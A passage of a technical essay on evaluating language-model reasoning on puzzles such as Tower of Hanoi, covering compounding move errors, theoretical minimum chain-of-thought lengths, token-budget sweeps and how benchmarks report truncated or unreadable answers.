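The squaring rule gives a test that needs only one measured score. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that rate it should solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and 25 nine-disk attempts would all fail a little over 40% of the time. R1's collapse at nine disks is therefore about what a constant error rate predicts.

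The formula also predicts that the first error comes on move k with probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p), which doesn't depend on N. A longer puzzle only adds later moves where a first error can occur. Among failed attempts, though, smaller puzzles will show somewhat earlier first errors because their move lists end sooner. Early first errors are therefore evidence against truncation but not against compounding.

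If Claude made an error on 1% of moves, about 39% of its attempts with either 10 or 12 disks would fail within the first 50 moves, and about 37% would get through the first 100. Shojaee and colleagues contrasted Claude's early failures with 12 disks and its longer runs with 10, but seeing one of each would be unsurprising even if the error rate were the same at both sizes.

Another pair of Apple results is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95% of attempts succeeded, its error rate was about 0.17% per move. At that rate, about 85% of ten-disk attempts should get past move 100, but Claude typically made its first error by around that point. This suggests an error rate of 0.7% to 1% per move, four to six times the rate with five disks. Compounding can still account for most of the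 fall in accuracy, but something also made individual moves less reliable. The context may have grown too long, the extra disks may have made each move harder to choose, or Claude may have worked through each move in less detail in its trace.

The Apple group also tested whether random sampling of tokens causes errors to pile up over long answers. It reran R1 at temperature zero, and the model failed with eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with sampling. On Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, compared with 44.1% success with sampling. The group concluded that sampling was not the main cause of collapse. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not rule out compounding errors. At temperature zero a model still makes a mistake whenever its most probable token is wrong, so p remains below 1. The eight-disk test also has only one standard puzzle,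 which a model answers in nearly the same way every time at temperature zero, so the rerun amounts to about one attempt, and a single attempt with an 18% chance of success will usually fail.

Compounding errors fit the results on the other puzzles poorly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to all four Apple puzzles with the same 5% error rate and finds that success should fall slowest on Blocks World and fastest on Hanoi. It calls Hanoi effectively unsolvable with five or more disks for any non-negligible error rate. But at a 5% error rate, the formula predicts 20% success with five disks, and Claude did far better than that.

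A uniform error rate can also overpredict success. At its error rate on five-disk Hanoi, Claude should solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle 98% of the time, but it almost never did. For its success rate to fall below 5%, it would have to make errors on about 24% of moves. That is too many to be slips in a routine it knows, so failure to find a plan is a much better explanation for River Crossing. For Hanoi, accumulated slips remain a serious possibility.

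### Which assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues state that their formula assumes independent steps, constant step accuracy and no self-correction. They use it for illustration and expect real models to depart from it.

If p is the chance of a correct move given that all earlier moves were correct, the chances multiply whether or not errors influence one another. An error that makes the next step harder doesn't lower the success rate any further, because the attempt has already failed. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* argues that such errors make the formula an upper bound, but this doesn't follow.

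Errors that cluster in certain attempts can even raise the success rate above the formula's prediction. If a model has 99.99% accuracy per move in half of its attempts and 99% in the other half, it will solve about 45% of ten-disk puzzles. With a constant accuracy equal to the average of the two, it would solve 0.6%. An evaluator who estimates p by pooling moves from many attempts could therefore badly underestimate performance on long puzzles.

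Researchers have disproved the assumption of a constant error rate more clearly than the others. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy declined over long tasks, even when they supplied the plan. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays nearly perfect for short outputs, then drops to zero around a characteristic length, faster than any constant error rate would allow. It fits the results with an error rate that grows with output length.

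Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a cause for this shape. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use attention to pick out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that each use of attention introduces a small error, that these errors add up over the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. If the errors tend to push in the same direction, the typical size of the total grows in proportion to length.

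Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, the predicted accuracy simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with the one for a constant error rate. Both are set to give 50% accuracy on eight disks, with c counted in moves.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating attention errors (q = 2) |
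|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

The second curve stays near perfect on small puzzles and then drops suddenly, as the Apple curves do. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks that included list reversal and repeated arithmetic. The formula fitted many of the results well, and a constant error rate did not. They offer their formula as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses on long tasks.

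But a good fit doesn't establish the cause. The formula deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one, and a version with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well, though its values of q are harder to interpret. The work does show that a curve steeper than constant compounding predicts is still compatible with accumulated small errors, so an evaluator can't infer a failure of planning from the steepness of the drop.

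Error rates may also vary from one step to the next. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides text into a few key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and many easy ones that follow from the words around them. If key tokens become rarer as a text grows, its reliability falls more slowly than p^t. This makes little difference on Hanoi, because the number of key tokens grows with the number of moves. Most of the tokens in a move are punctuation, but at least one depends on the position of the disks.

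Hanoi moves vary in difficulty, though. Every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk in place. *LEAD* (2026) estimated error counts for each step by sampling o4-mini 25 times per step on Hanoi and 50 times on Checker Jumping. Most errors on Hanoi were in choosing the move, while most on Checker Jumping were in updating the board afterwards, perhaps because transformers have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. A single value of p combines these mistakes, and a wrong choice of move may equally reflect a poor grasp of the procedure or a slip.

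A model can find and fix mistakes in its trace before writing the final answer, which makes the answer more accurate than the first draft. It can also recover from a legal but unhelpful move in the final list, because the Apple simulator accepts any legal route to the goal, so such a move only makes the solution longer. For the Apple data, p is therefore best read as the chance of avoiding a fatal move after any checking the model has done.

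### How much reasoning a transformer needs

Theoretical work on transformers shows that some problems with very short answers require long traces, so length can't always be separated from difficulty. The calculations so far assume that length causes failures for reasons that have little to do with difficulty.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a computation in which each step uses the result of the last soon exceeds what those layers can do for a single token. Writing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, avoids this limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that generating T tokens runs T passes in sequence instead of one, and each pass can use the tokens produced by earlier passes.

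One such problem is to find the final order of five cards after a list of shuffles. The answer is always five symbols long, but the solver must combine all the shuffles. Mathematicians call this the word problem of a finite group. *Ceiling of a Task* reports that small transformers trained on such problems reached perfect accuracy at every tested length with a chain of thought. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Open-weight reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their chains, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the list grew.

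The chain of thought must grow faster with input length for some problems than for others. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds more on inherently sequential problems.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for specific tasks. The simplest is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A model can solve it by writing the running result after each digit, so the chain has as many steps as the string has digits. The proof that the chain can't be much shorter uses an idealized transformer in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. If the chain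 grows more slowly than the input, it is possible to fix some of the digits so that every head looks only at those. The transformer's answer then doesn't depend on the remaining digits. But changing any one of them changes the parity, so the transformer must get some strings wrong.

A long input alone does not create this requirement. The same idealized transformer can tell whether a string is all ones without any chain, because one attention head can detect a zero. Extra tokens help only if they carry intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues show that a chain of meaningless dots would have to be enormously longer than a real one to solve parity. They also prove that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input when the task is finding the median of a list, multiplying numbers, or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

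Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, reach similar results from a different idealization, which limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part for each new token. They prove that the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks: deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, finding three numbers that satisfy an equation, and deciding whether a path exists in a network. For following a chain of pointers, where each entry names the next one to look up, the required length depends on the number of pointers to follow, not on the size of the whole input. GPT-5.2's token use on the first three tasks grew roughly in proportion to the input, as the theory predicts, and accuracy fell when the researchers set the token budget too low.

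These theorems describe worst-case growth rates, so they don't give the number of tokens a particular puzzle needs. Both sets of minimum lengths also apply to idealized transformers, and Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic ones could use shorter chains. Real traces can be far longer than the minimum. The method taught in school for multiplying two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues construct a chain of about N × log(N). Tomlinson and colleagues found that frontier models often used many more tokens than the paper's bounds require. A long trace may therefore come from an inefficient method as well as from a demanding problem.

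*On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) proposes dividing the minimum length into three parts. The first comes from choices that the solver must make in a certain order, because each limits the next. The second comes from sequential calculations within a step. The third is overhead, such as summarizing earlier text, backtracking and deriving results again. Counting thinking tokens gives only the total of the three. A different architecture could reduce the overhead without changing the task, but the first two parts belong to the problem itself.

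The four Apple puzzles differ in how far this theory applies to them. Tower of Hanoi needs a long output because the prompt asks for every move, but a solver can work out any move directly from its number in the list. The disk to move is one plus the number of times 2 divides the move number, and a similar rule gives the pegs. A long Hanoi answer therefore doesn't prove that the puzzle needs long sequential reasoning. By contrast, finding the shortest Blocks World plan, which the revised Apple prompt doesn't require, is NP-hard. Tomlinson and colleagues note that no chain whose length grows only as a fixed power of the input size can solve every case of such a problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

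If a problem requires long chains of reasoning, a transformer working without tools cannot solve sufficiently large instances within a fixed token budget, however well it reasons. The output is truncated, but the failure also reflects how much sequential computation the problem requires. Raising the budget allows the model to do more of that computation.

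## Experiments that vary the token budget

In a budget sweep, a model attempts the same puzzles under several token budgets. Accuracy should rise with the budget if truncation caused the failures, but change little if the model has no workable plan. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only if they record which responses ran out of tokens, because truncated responses and wrong answers both score zero.

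### How to run a sweep

The evaluator keeps the puzzles, prompt, temperature and answer-reading script fixed and changes only the token cap. The cap often doubles from one run to the next, starting at a value that truncates most responses and ending at one that truncates almost none. For puzzles that require a full list of moves, a cap below the length of the correct list is useless. A ten-disk Hanoi answer takes about 10,000 tokens, so every attempt with a 4,000-token cap would fail.

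For each response, the evaluator records whether it ended on its own, whether it contains a readable answer and whether that answer is correct. The evaluator then looks for a plateau, a range of token caps over which accuracy stops rising. A plateau rules out truncation as the cause of the remaining errors only if nearly all responses finish. If 40% still hit the highest cap, the model may need far more tokens, or it may be stuck in a loop.

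If a model runs at temperature zero and isn't told its token limit, the limit has no effect on the text before the cutoff. The evaluator can therefore save one long run, cut the text at each shorter length and score what remains, instead of running the model again for each limit.

### Four ways to change the amount of computation

A cap on total output is only one way to vary how much a model computes. The alternatives answer different questions.

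| Change | Effect on the response | What a gain in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher hard cap | The trace and answer share more room | Some truncated responses were heading for a correct answer |
| Later forced end to thinking | The trace may run longer before the model has to answer | The extra reasoning was useful |
| Higher effort setting | The model tends to write a longer trace from the start | The model had been stopping too soon |
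| More samples per puzzle | The model makes more attempts of the same kind | The model can solve the puzzle some of the time |

The choice between a hard cap and a forced end to thinking can greatly change the result. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, found that Qwen3-8B, an open model, solved 18.0% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K under a hard cap of 256 tokens. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of the same problems. When they ended its reasoning trace after 256 tokens, it kept at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy of 74.0%.

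The two studies used different models, but the room left for the answer probably matters more. In the second study, the software counted the tokens in the trace and, at the limit, forced the model to output the marker that closes it. The model could then keep writing up to a total of 10,000 tokens, so it could continue its reasoning in the answer. The result shows that 256 tokens of trace were enough, but the model may have used more than 256 tokens to reason.

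Forcing a model to stop and answer can also show whether a truncated trace already contained most of the solution. Nie and colleagues took 106 MATH-500 competition problems on which Qwen3-8B's trace had run past 1,024 tokens. A script that searched the truncated traces for an answer found the correct one for 10.4% of the problems. When the researchers gave each trace back to the model with thinking turned off and 256 new tokens for the answer, accuracy rose to 35.8%. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because the model had not stated its answer in time, although it could also have used the new tokens to reason further.

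Nie and colleagues also tested a limit of 256 tokens for the trace with another 256 reserved for the answer, but the reservation may never have taken effect. The results matched those of an ordinary 512-token cap in GSM8K accuracy (56.0%), average length (460 tokens), and the share of responses that hit the cap (62.6%). That would be a strange coincidence if the trace had been cut off at 256 tokens. This makes the test harder to trust than their others as evidence for their conclusion that short traces are simply of poor quality.

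Changing the effort setting tests early stopping better than raising the token budget does. A model that stops after 20,000 tokens of a 64,000-token budget gains nothing from a larger budget, but it may write more at a higher effort setting. Estermann and Wattenhofer found that higher effort let o3-mini solve larger Tents grids. Shojaee and colleagues report that o3-mini's accuracy on the Apple puzzles eventually collapsed at both medium and high effort. Developers don't publish exactly what the setting does, so evaluators have to measure how many tokens the model produces at each level.

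### Splitting the score by whether the response finished

Nie and colleagues write accuracy at a cap of b tokens as the sum of two parts:

A(b) = F(b) × c(b) + (1 − F(b)) × t(b).

F(b) is the share of responses that finish within b tokens, c(b) is the accuracy of those responses, and t(b) is the accuracy of the truncated ones. The formula holds by definition, because every response either finishes or is truncated. It shows that the same score can have very different causes.

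Here is a hypothetical example with 100 puzzles at each of two sizes, both under an 8,000-token cap.

| Hypothetical size | Finished responses | Correct among finished | Truncated responses | Correct among truncated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 3 (5%) | 39% |
| B | 95 | 39 (41%) | 5 | 0 | 39% |

For size A, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39. Most of the failures are truncations, so a higher cap could raise the score a lot. For size B, a higher cap could correct at most the five truncated responses, which would raise the score to 44%. The other 56 failures are wrong answers that the model finished within the cap.

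By the same reasoning, when a benchmark reports truncation, raising the token cap can increase a model's score by at most the share of responses that are both truncated and wrong. This limit applies only to hard caps, because raising one leaves finished responses unchanged. A higher effort setting could change those responses too.

In puzzles that require a full list of moves, t(b) is practically zero, because an incomplete list never reaches the goal. On math questions it can be large. With a 512-token cap on GSM8K, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. But 31.8% of the truncated responses also received credit, which brought overall accuracy to 56.9%. When the scoring script's other ways of finding an answer failed, it took the last number in the text.

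Without that kind of help, accuracy fell below 6%. Much of the drop reflects formatting. More than a third of the responses had finished and nearly all of those were right, so most of them must have lacked the expected answer marker. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to truncated traces, which rarely state an answer in the expected form, but truncation can't explain all of it.

### What the sweeps found

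The next table shows some of Nie and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and they used five of them.

| Cap (tokens) | BIG-Bench Hard, thinking on | BIG-Bench Hard, thinking off | MATH-500, thinking on | MATH-500, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16.6% | 49.9% | 4.2% | 16.6% |
| 512 | 45.8% | 66.4% | 6.2% | 40.6% |
| 1,024 | 73.6% | 75.1% | 18.0% | 59.8% |
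| 2,048 | 86.0% | 75.1% | 44.0% | 64.4% |

At low token caps, the model scored higher without a reasoning trace because it had enough tokens to answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning trace began to help somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, the model still scored lower with the trace at 2,048 tokens, but slightly higher at 4,096 in a separate set of runs (71.0% against 68.6%).

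In one of the five tasks, the model must work out where three objects end up after a series of swaps. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B solved 0.8% of these problems with a cap of 256 tokens and 99.2% with a cap of 2,048. An evaluator who had tested only the lower cap might have concluded that the model couldn't keep track of three objects.

Nie and colleagues made a milder version of this mistake themselves. They classed 419 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems as "impossible" because Qwen3-8B had not solved them at any cap up to 512 tokens. At a cap of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 93.1%, leaving about 90 problems unsolved. If the runs are comparable, at least three quarters of the "impossible" problems were solvable with a higher cap.

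A shared cap can also distort comparisons between models. At 512 tokens with thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% on GSM8K, against 56.9% for the 8B model, because only 0.7% of the 27B model's responses finished. With thinking off, the 27B model scored 95.5% and the 8B model scored 93.1%. If two models' accuracy collapses at different puzzle sizes under the same cap, the model that fails earlier may just write more per puzzle.

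None of these tasks is a size-scaled puzzle. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math questions, and three of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks cover Boolean expressions, causal judgments and dates. The other two, tracking shuffled objects and deducing the order of five objects, resemble puzzles, but the researchers used only one size of each. Their sweeps therefore show how badly a low cap can distort a score, but not how the required budget grows with N.

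### Predicting accuracy at a cap nobody has tested

Some of the paper's evidence for the formula is weaker than it looks, because when F, c and t all come from the same runs as the score, the formula reproduces the score automatically. Testing the formula requires using the two accuracies measured at one token cap to predict the score at another.

On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracies measured at 512 tokens predicted the score at 2,048 tokens to within 0.8 percentage points and the score at 1,024 to within 4.3. On MATH-500, a prediction for 2,048 tokens based on 1,024 was off by about 12 points. In the published figures, only one of the 500 responses (0.2%) finished at 1,024 tokens, and it happened to be correct. Applying that 100% accuracy to the share of responses that finished at 2,048 tokens, and the 17.8% accuracy of truncated responses to the rest, predicts a score of 32%. The model actually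 scored 44%, mainly because truncated responses were twice as accurate at 2,048 tokens as at 1,024.

Responses that finish early also tend to come from easier problems. By 2,048 tokens, accuracy among finished MATH-500 responses had fallen to 78.7%. Unfinished responses might therefore be less accurate than the finished ones, even if they were allowed to finish. In the hypothetical example, size A might end up well below 90%.

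The prediction also requires the share of responses that finish within the new cap, which can only be measured by running the model at that cap. A small sample may be enough. In 20 trials with 50 GSM8K problems each, the average prediction error across the sweep was about 3.5 points.

Sweeps can be noisy even at temperature zero. The thinking score on MATH-500 at 2,048 tokens was 44.0% on one type of processor and 54.8% on another. Nie and colleagues say that rounding differences between processors usually change scores by about five points. A ten-point difference between two token caps is hard to interpret if the runs used different hardware.

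### The smallest sufficient budget as a measure of difficulty

Two studies from mid-2026 use the token budget a model needs as a measure. Oladri and colleagues define the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest one at which a model reaches at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy and stays there at all larger budgets. They tested trace limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens on 200 problems from each of three sets. The minimum was 256 tokens for both GSM8K and MATH-500, but this was the lowest limit tested, so the true minimum could be lower. For MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval extends to 4,096 tokens.

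None of the budgets tested was sufficient for problems from the AIME competition. Even in the "uncapped" condition, which still had a ceiling of 10,000 tokens, 43.5% of responses never finished their trace. Only 11.5% of these unfinished responses were correct, compared with 96.5% of the finished ones. Nie and colleagues' formula gives the overall score: 0.565 × 0.965 + 0.435 × 0.115 = 59.5%.

The AIME responses may have gone unfinished because the problems were too hard or because the model got stuck. Oladri and colleagues note that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 are prone to loops in which they never close the reasoning trace. They also found that a problem's position in the competition, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether a response finished. This suggests that looping caused some of the failures. But many of the responses behind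 the reference score were also cut off, so the study can't show how the model would have scored with a much larger budget.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measure difficulty separately for each question. They split a finished trace into steps at its line breaks, then make the model answer after each step, starting from zero steps. They define a question's difficulty as the number of steps before the first correct answer. Most of their tests used questions about images and diagrams, but they also ran smaller tests on AIME and on GPQA, a set of science questions.

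The models often answered correctly with no reasoning steps, although their full traces were much longer. Sometimes they reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one as they kept reasoning, so accuracy in a budget sweep can peak and then fall as the token cap rises. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, but doing so requires the answer key.

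Some of those early correct answers may be lucky guesses, since a model that answers a four-option question after each of twenty steps has many chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost a correct answer more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. This is good evidence that the losses are real, but lucky guesses can still affect the difficulty scores of multiple-choice questions.

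Neither measure separates the need for computation from intrinsic difficulty. In Hanoi, the smallest sufficient total budget grows from about 310 tokens with five disks to 10,230 with ten, even for a solver that knows the routine perfectly. Puzzles with short answers can also require long traces. For example, checking whether a long string has an even number of ones takes many steps, even though each one is easy. A wordy model also needs a larger budget than a concise one for the same puzzle, and Caldarella and colleagues state that their measure depends on the model.

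The measures also stop being useful at the sizes where accuracy collapses. If no prefix of the trace leads to a correct answer, the question's difficulty is undefined. If a model's uncapped accuracy is zero, every budget reaches 95% of it. An evaluator can therefore use the smallest sufficient budget to track how much a model writes as a puzzle grows, but only up to the size where the model stops solving it.

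Counting only the trace would make the measure more useful for puzzles with long answers. An evaluator could force the trace to end at different lengths and always leave enough room for the full list of moves. If the model did not need a longer trace for nine disks than for six, planning would be an unlikely cause of any drop in accuracy. If it needed a much longer one, it would be either searching for a plan or rehearsing the moves, and reading the trace should show which.

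### Thinking and standard models at equal token budgets

Reasoning models use far more tokens per attempt than standard models, so comparing one attempt from each is arguably unfair. Shojaee and colleagues compared the models' pass@k scores at equal total computation. For example, if a reasoning model uses 20,000 tokens on one attempt and a standard model uses 2,000, the standard model gets ten attempts and needs only one to succeed.

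The extra attempts let the standard models match the reasoning models on MATH-500. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. In the average over all four puzzle types, the reasoning models led only at medium sizes, and both kinds of model scored near zero at large sizes at every budget tested.

The flat curve at large sizes shows that neither kind of model was close to succeeding, so more attempts of the same length would not have helped much. It also makes it unlikely that the reasoning models failed only because thinking used up tokens that would have been more useful for direct attempts.

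The curve is much weaker evidence about why they failed. More attempts don't raise the token limit on each attempt, so an answer that is too long to fit in the first won't fit in the twenty-fifth either. The curve would also be flat if a model stopped early every time or if a puzzle had no solution. Averaging over the four puzzles also hides any differences between them.

Accumulated errors in individual moves would also keep the curve of success against token budget flat. At the error rate per move implied by its eight-disk Hanoi score, DeepSeek-R1 would solve the ten-disk puzzle about once in 930 attempts, and its chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be under 3%. A 50% chance would require about 645 attempts, and the move lists alone would take 6.6 million tokens. A model that can follow the procedure apart from occasional errors would therefore appear unable to solve the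 puzzle at any budget an evaluator is likely to try.

Small samples make a low success rate hard to distinguish from zero. Shojaee and colleagues planned for 25 responses per puzzle size. A model that solved one puzzle in ten would fail all 25 about 7% of the time, so a score of zero at one size is compatible with occasional success. Zeros at several consecutive sizes are stronger evidence that the success rate is close to zero.

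The failed attempts contain more information than the curve. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sampled eight answers per question from two Qwen3 models, with thinking on and off, on math and multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Wrong answers matched more often with thinking on in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points.

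His tests didn't include puzzles, but the method would work on them too. If the first errors in repeated Hanoi attempts are scattered across different moves, random slips are the likely cause. If they all occur at the same move, the model probably makes a systematic error in the procedure. His result also means that agreement between attempts is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, which matters for majority voting on long runs.

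### How puzzle benchmarks report caps and missing answers

Most benchmarks don't vary the token cap, so their authors need to report whether it mattered. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) used logic puzzles in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house, and they adjusted the number of houses and attributes. They gave o3-mini up to 100,000 tokens per response and GPT-4o mini, which writes no separate reasoning trace, up to 16,384. They explain that the larger cap makes room for o3-mini's trace.

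Different token caps are reasonable here because the answer is only a small table, and a low shared cap would have penalized the reasoning model. The comparison is then between the two models as people would normally use them, not with equal computation. On the English puzzles with four houses and five attributes, o3-mini solved 40%. It isn't possible to tell from the cap alone how many of the failures were truncations.

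Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on 195 long Chinese logic problems for their benchmark, *HyperLogic*. Each problem had several questions and counted as solved only if every answer was right. GLM-5.3 hit its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 runs. These runs counted as wrong in its score of 45.6%.

Even if all 99 runs without a readable answer had ended in a correct one, GLM-5.3 would have scored about 62.5%, well below Claude Opus 5 (74.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (77.6%). Truncation can't fully explain its gap to those two models, but it could explain why GLM-5.3 ranked below DeepSeek V4 Pro (51.8%), Grok 4.6 (52.5%) and Kimi K3 (57.9%). Among the runs with a readable answer, GLM-5.3 solved about 55%, although these were probably the easier problems.

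The scores on individual questions support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 answered 67.2% of them correctly, the lowest of the seven models. If its 99 runs without an answer had as many questions on average as its other runs, its accuracy on those other runs was about 81%, close to the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

*HyperLogic* also reports the length of correct and incorrect responses, which helps to separate truncation from stopping too soon. On the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5 used a median of 73,400 reasoning tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong, so its typical wrong answer ended far below the token cap. GLM-5.3's wrong answers were slightly longer than its correct ones, at 67,800 tokens against 63,700. A larger cap might help GLM-5.3, whereas Claude would first need to use more of the tokens it already has.

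All seven models ran at their highest available effort setting. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly used medium effort to test models on riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from an online forum. A score at one effort setting can't show whether a model's accuracy has reached a plateau.

The forum benchmark has a more careful procedure for answers that are missing only because of their format. Each response has to end with a line that gives the answer in a set form. If that line is missing, the software shows the model the end of its response and prompts it to commit to one answer. If that fails, the software uses the last line of text as the answer and flags the result. This procedure keeps a model from losing credit for a solved puzzle over a formatting mistake. It also gives the model an extra chance to decide, so it is useful that Sharma and colleagues record which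 responses needed it.

Althoubi keeps a similar record by reporting the share of readable answers next to every accuracy figure. When he skipped this step, one model appeared to give 20 different answers to questions with four options, but only four remained after he removed the unreadable responses.

Evaluators also have to check that a setting took effect. Sharma and colleagues requested a cap of 4,096 tokens, but the software that connected them to the models could not enforce it. Depending on the model, 7% to 63% of responses ran past that length, and none was truncated. If the cap had worked, scores on the same benchmark could have been very different. Althoubi describes a similar case in which another researcher tried to turn off a model's thinking mode, and the provider accepted the request but ignored it.

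Time limits can act as hidden token caps, since long responses take longer to produce. *HyperLogic* allowed three hours per attempt. Sharma and colleagues excluded failed requests, including timeouts, from their accuracy figures, and they warn that this inflates slow models' scores. On their main set of 255 puzzles, Kimi K3 scored 60.7% with 26 failed requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.0% with none. If the failures had counted as wrong, Kimi K3 would have scored 54.5%, below GPT-5.6 Sol.

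## Experiments that lengthen a task without making its steps harder

Evaluators can also test the effect of length by giving a model the plan and adding more steps while keeping each one trivial. If accuracy still falls, the model is having trouble carrying out the steps, since it doesn't have to work out what they are.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues built a task of this kind from a dictionary and simple addition. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words and gives each a whole number from −99 to 99. The model then receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total that starts at zero. The words it receives serve as the plan, since they specify which numbers to look up, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge it needs.

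In their sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. If the words arrive one at a time, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. If all three arrive together, the correct reply is −7. The researchers can therefore lengthen the task by adding turns (exchanges with the model) or by putting more words in each turn.

The replies are scored in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if the total before it was wrong. Suppose the correct total at the second step is 57, but a model replies 67. If the third step subtracts 64 and the model replies 3, that reply counts toward turn accuracy because 67 − 64 = 3, but the run has already failed on task accuracy.

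### How accuracy fell over many turns

The first experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each turn contained one word, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

To fall that fast, a model must get more than 4.5% of its turns wrong on average. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have lasted 69 turns. A near-perfect score on the first step therefore poorly predicts how long a model will last. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no more knowledge or planning than the smaller models already had.

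Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly but remained much higher than on the full task. Most of the drop in accuracy on the full task therefore came from having to keep track of the total while also looking up words.

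The researchers counted formatting mistakes as errors, and about a tenth of samples contained one. Qwen3-8B made these mistakes more often because it wrote out the sum inside the answer tags, where only the result was allowed. The researchers argue that formatting was not the main cause of failure. But even occasional formatting mistakes can shorten a model's measured horizon, because an error rate below 5% per turn is enough to end half the runs within 15 turns.

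### Planting mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy also declined as the runs went on. The growing context may have made each update harder, or the models may have become less accurate after seeing their own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Either would produce the same decline in an ordinary run, because longer histories also contain more mistakes.

To separate them, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any drop from the first turn must come from the longer context. If accuracy at the same turn falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors themselves are lowering it.

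The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a perfect history, and their accuracy fell further when the history contained more planted errors. Larger models handled the long context better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all without thinking, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Errors may have this effect because language models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so a transcript full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely.

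Turn accuracy would penalize a model that corrected a planted error, since the correct total would not follow from the previous reply. This is unlikely to explain much of the decline, because a model that answers directly can't add up a hundred earlier words at once and so has no practical way to recover the correct total.

But self-conditioning can't explain the fall in task accuracy, because a run has already failed by the time its history contains a mistake. In a Hanoi answer, earlier mistakes could contribute to the first illegal move only if they were in the reasoning trace or were legal moves that led away from the goal.

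### Whether thinking protects a model from its own mistakes

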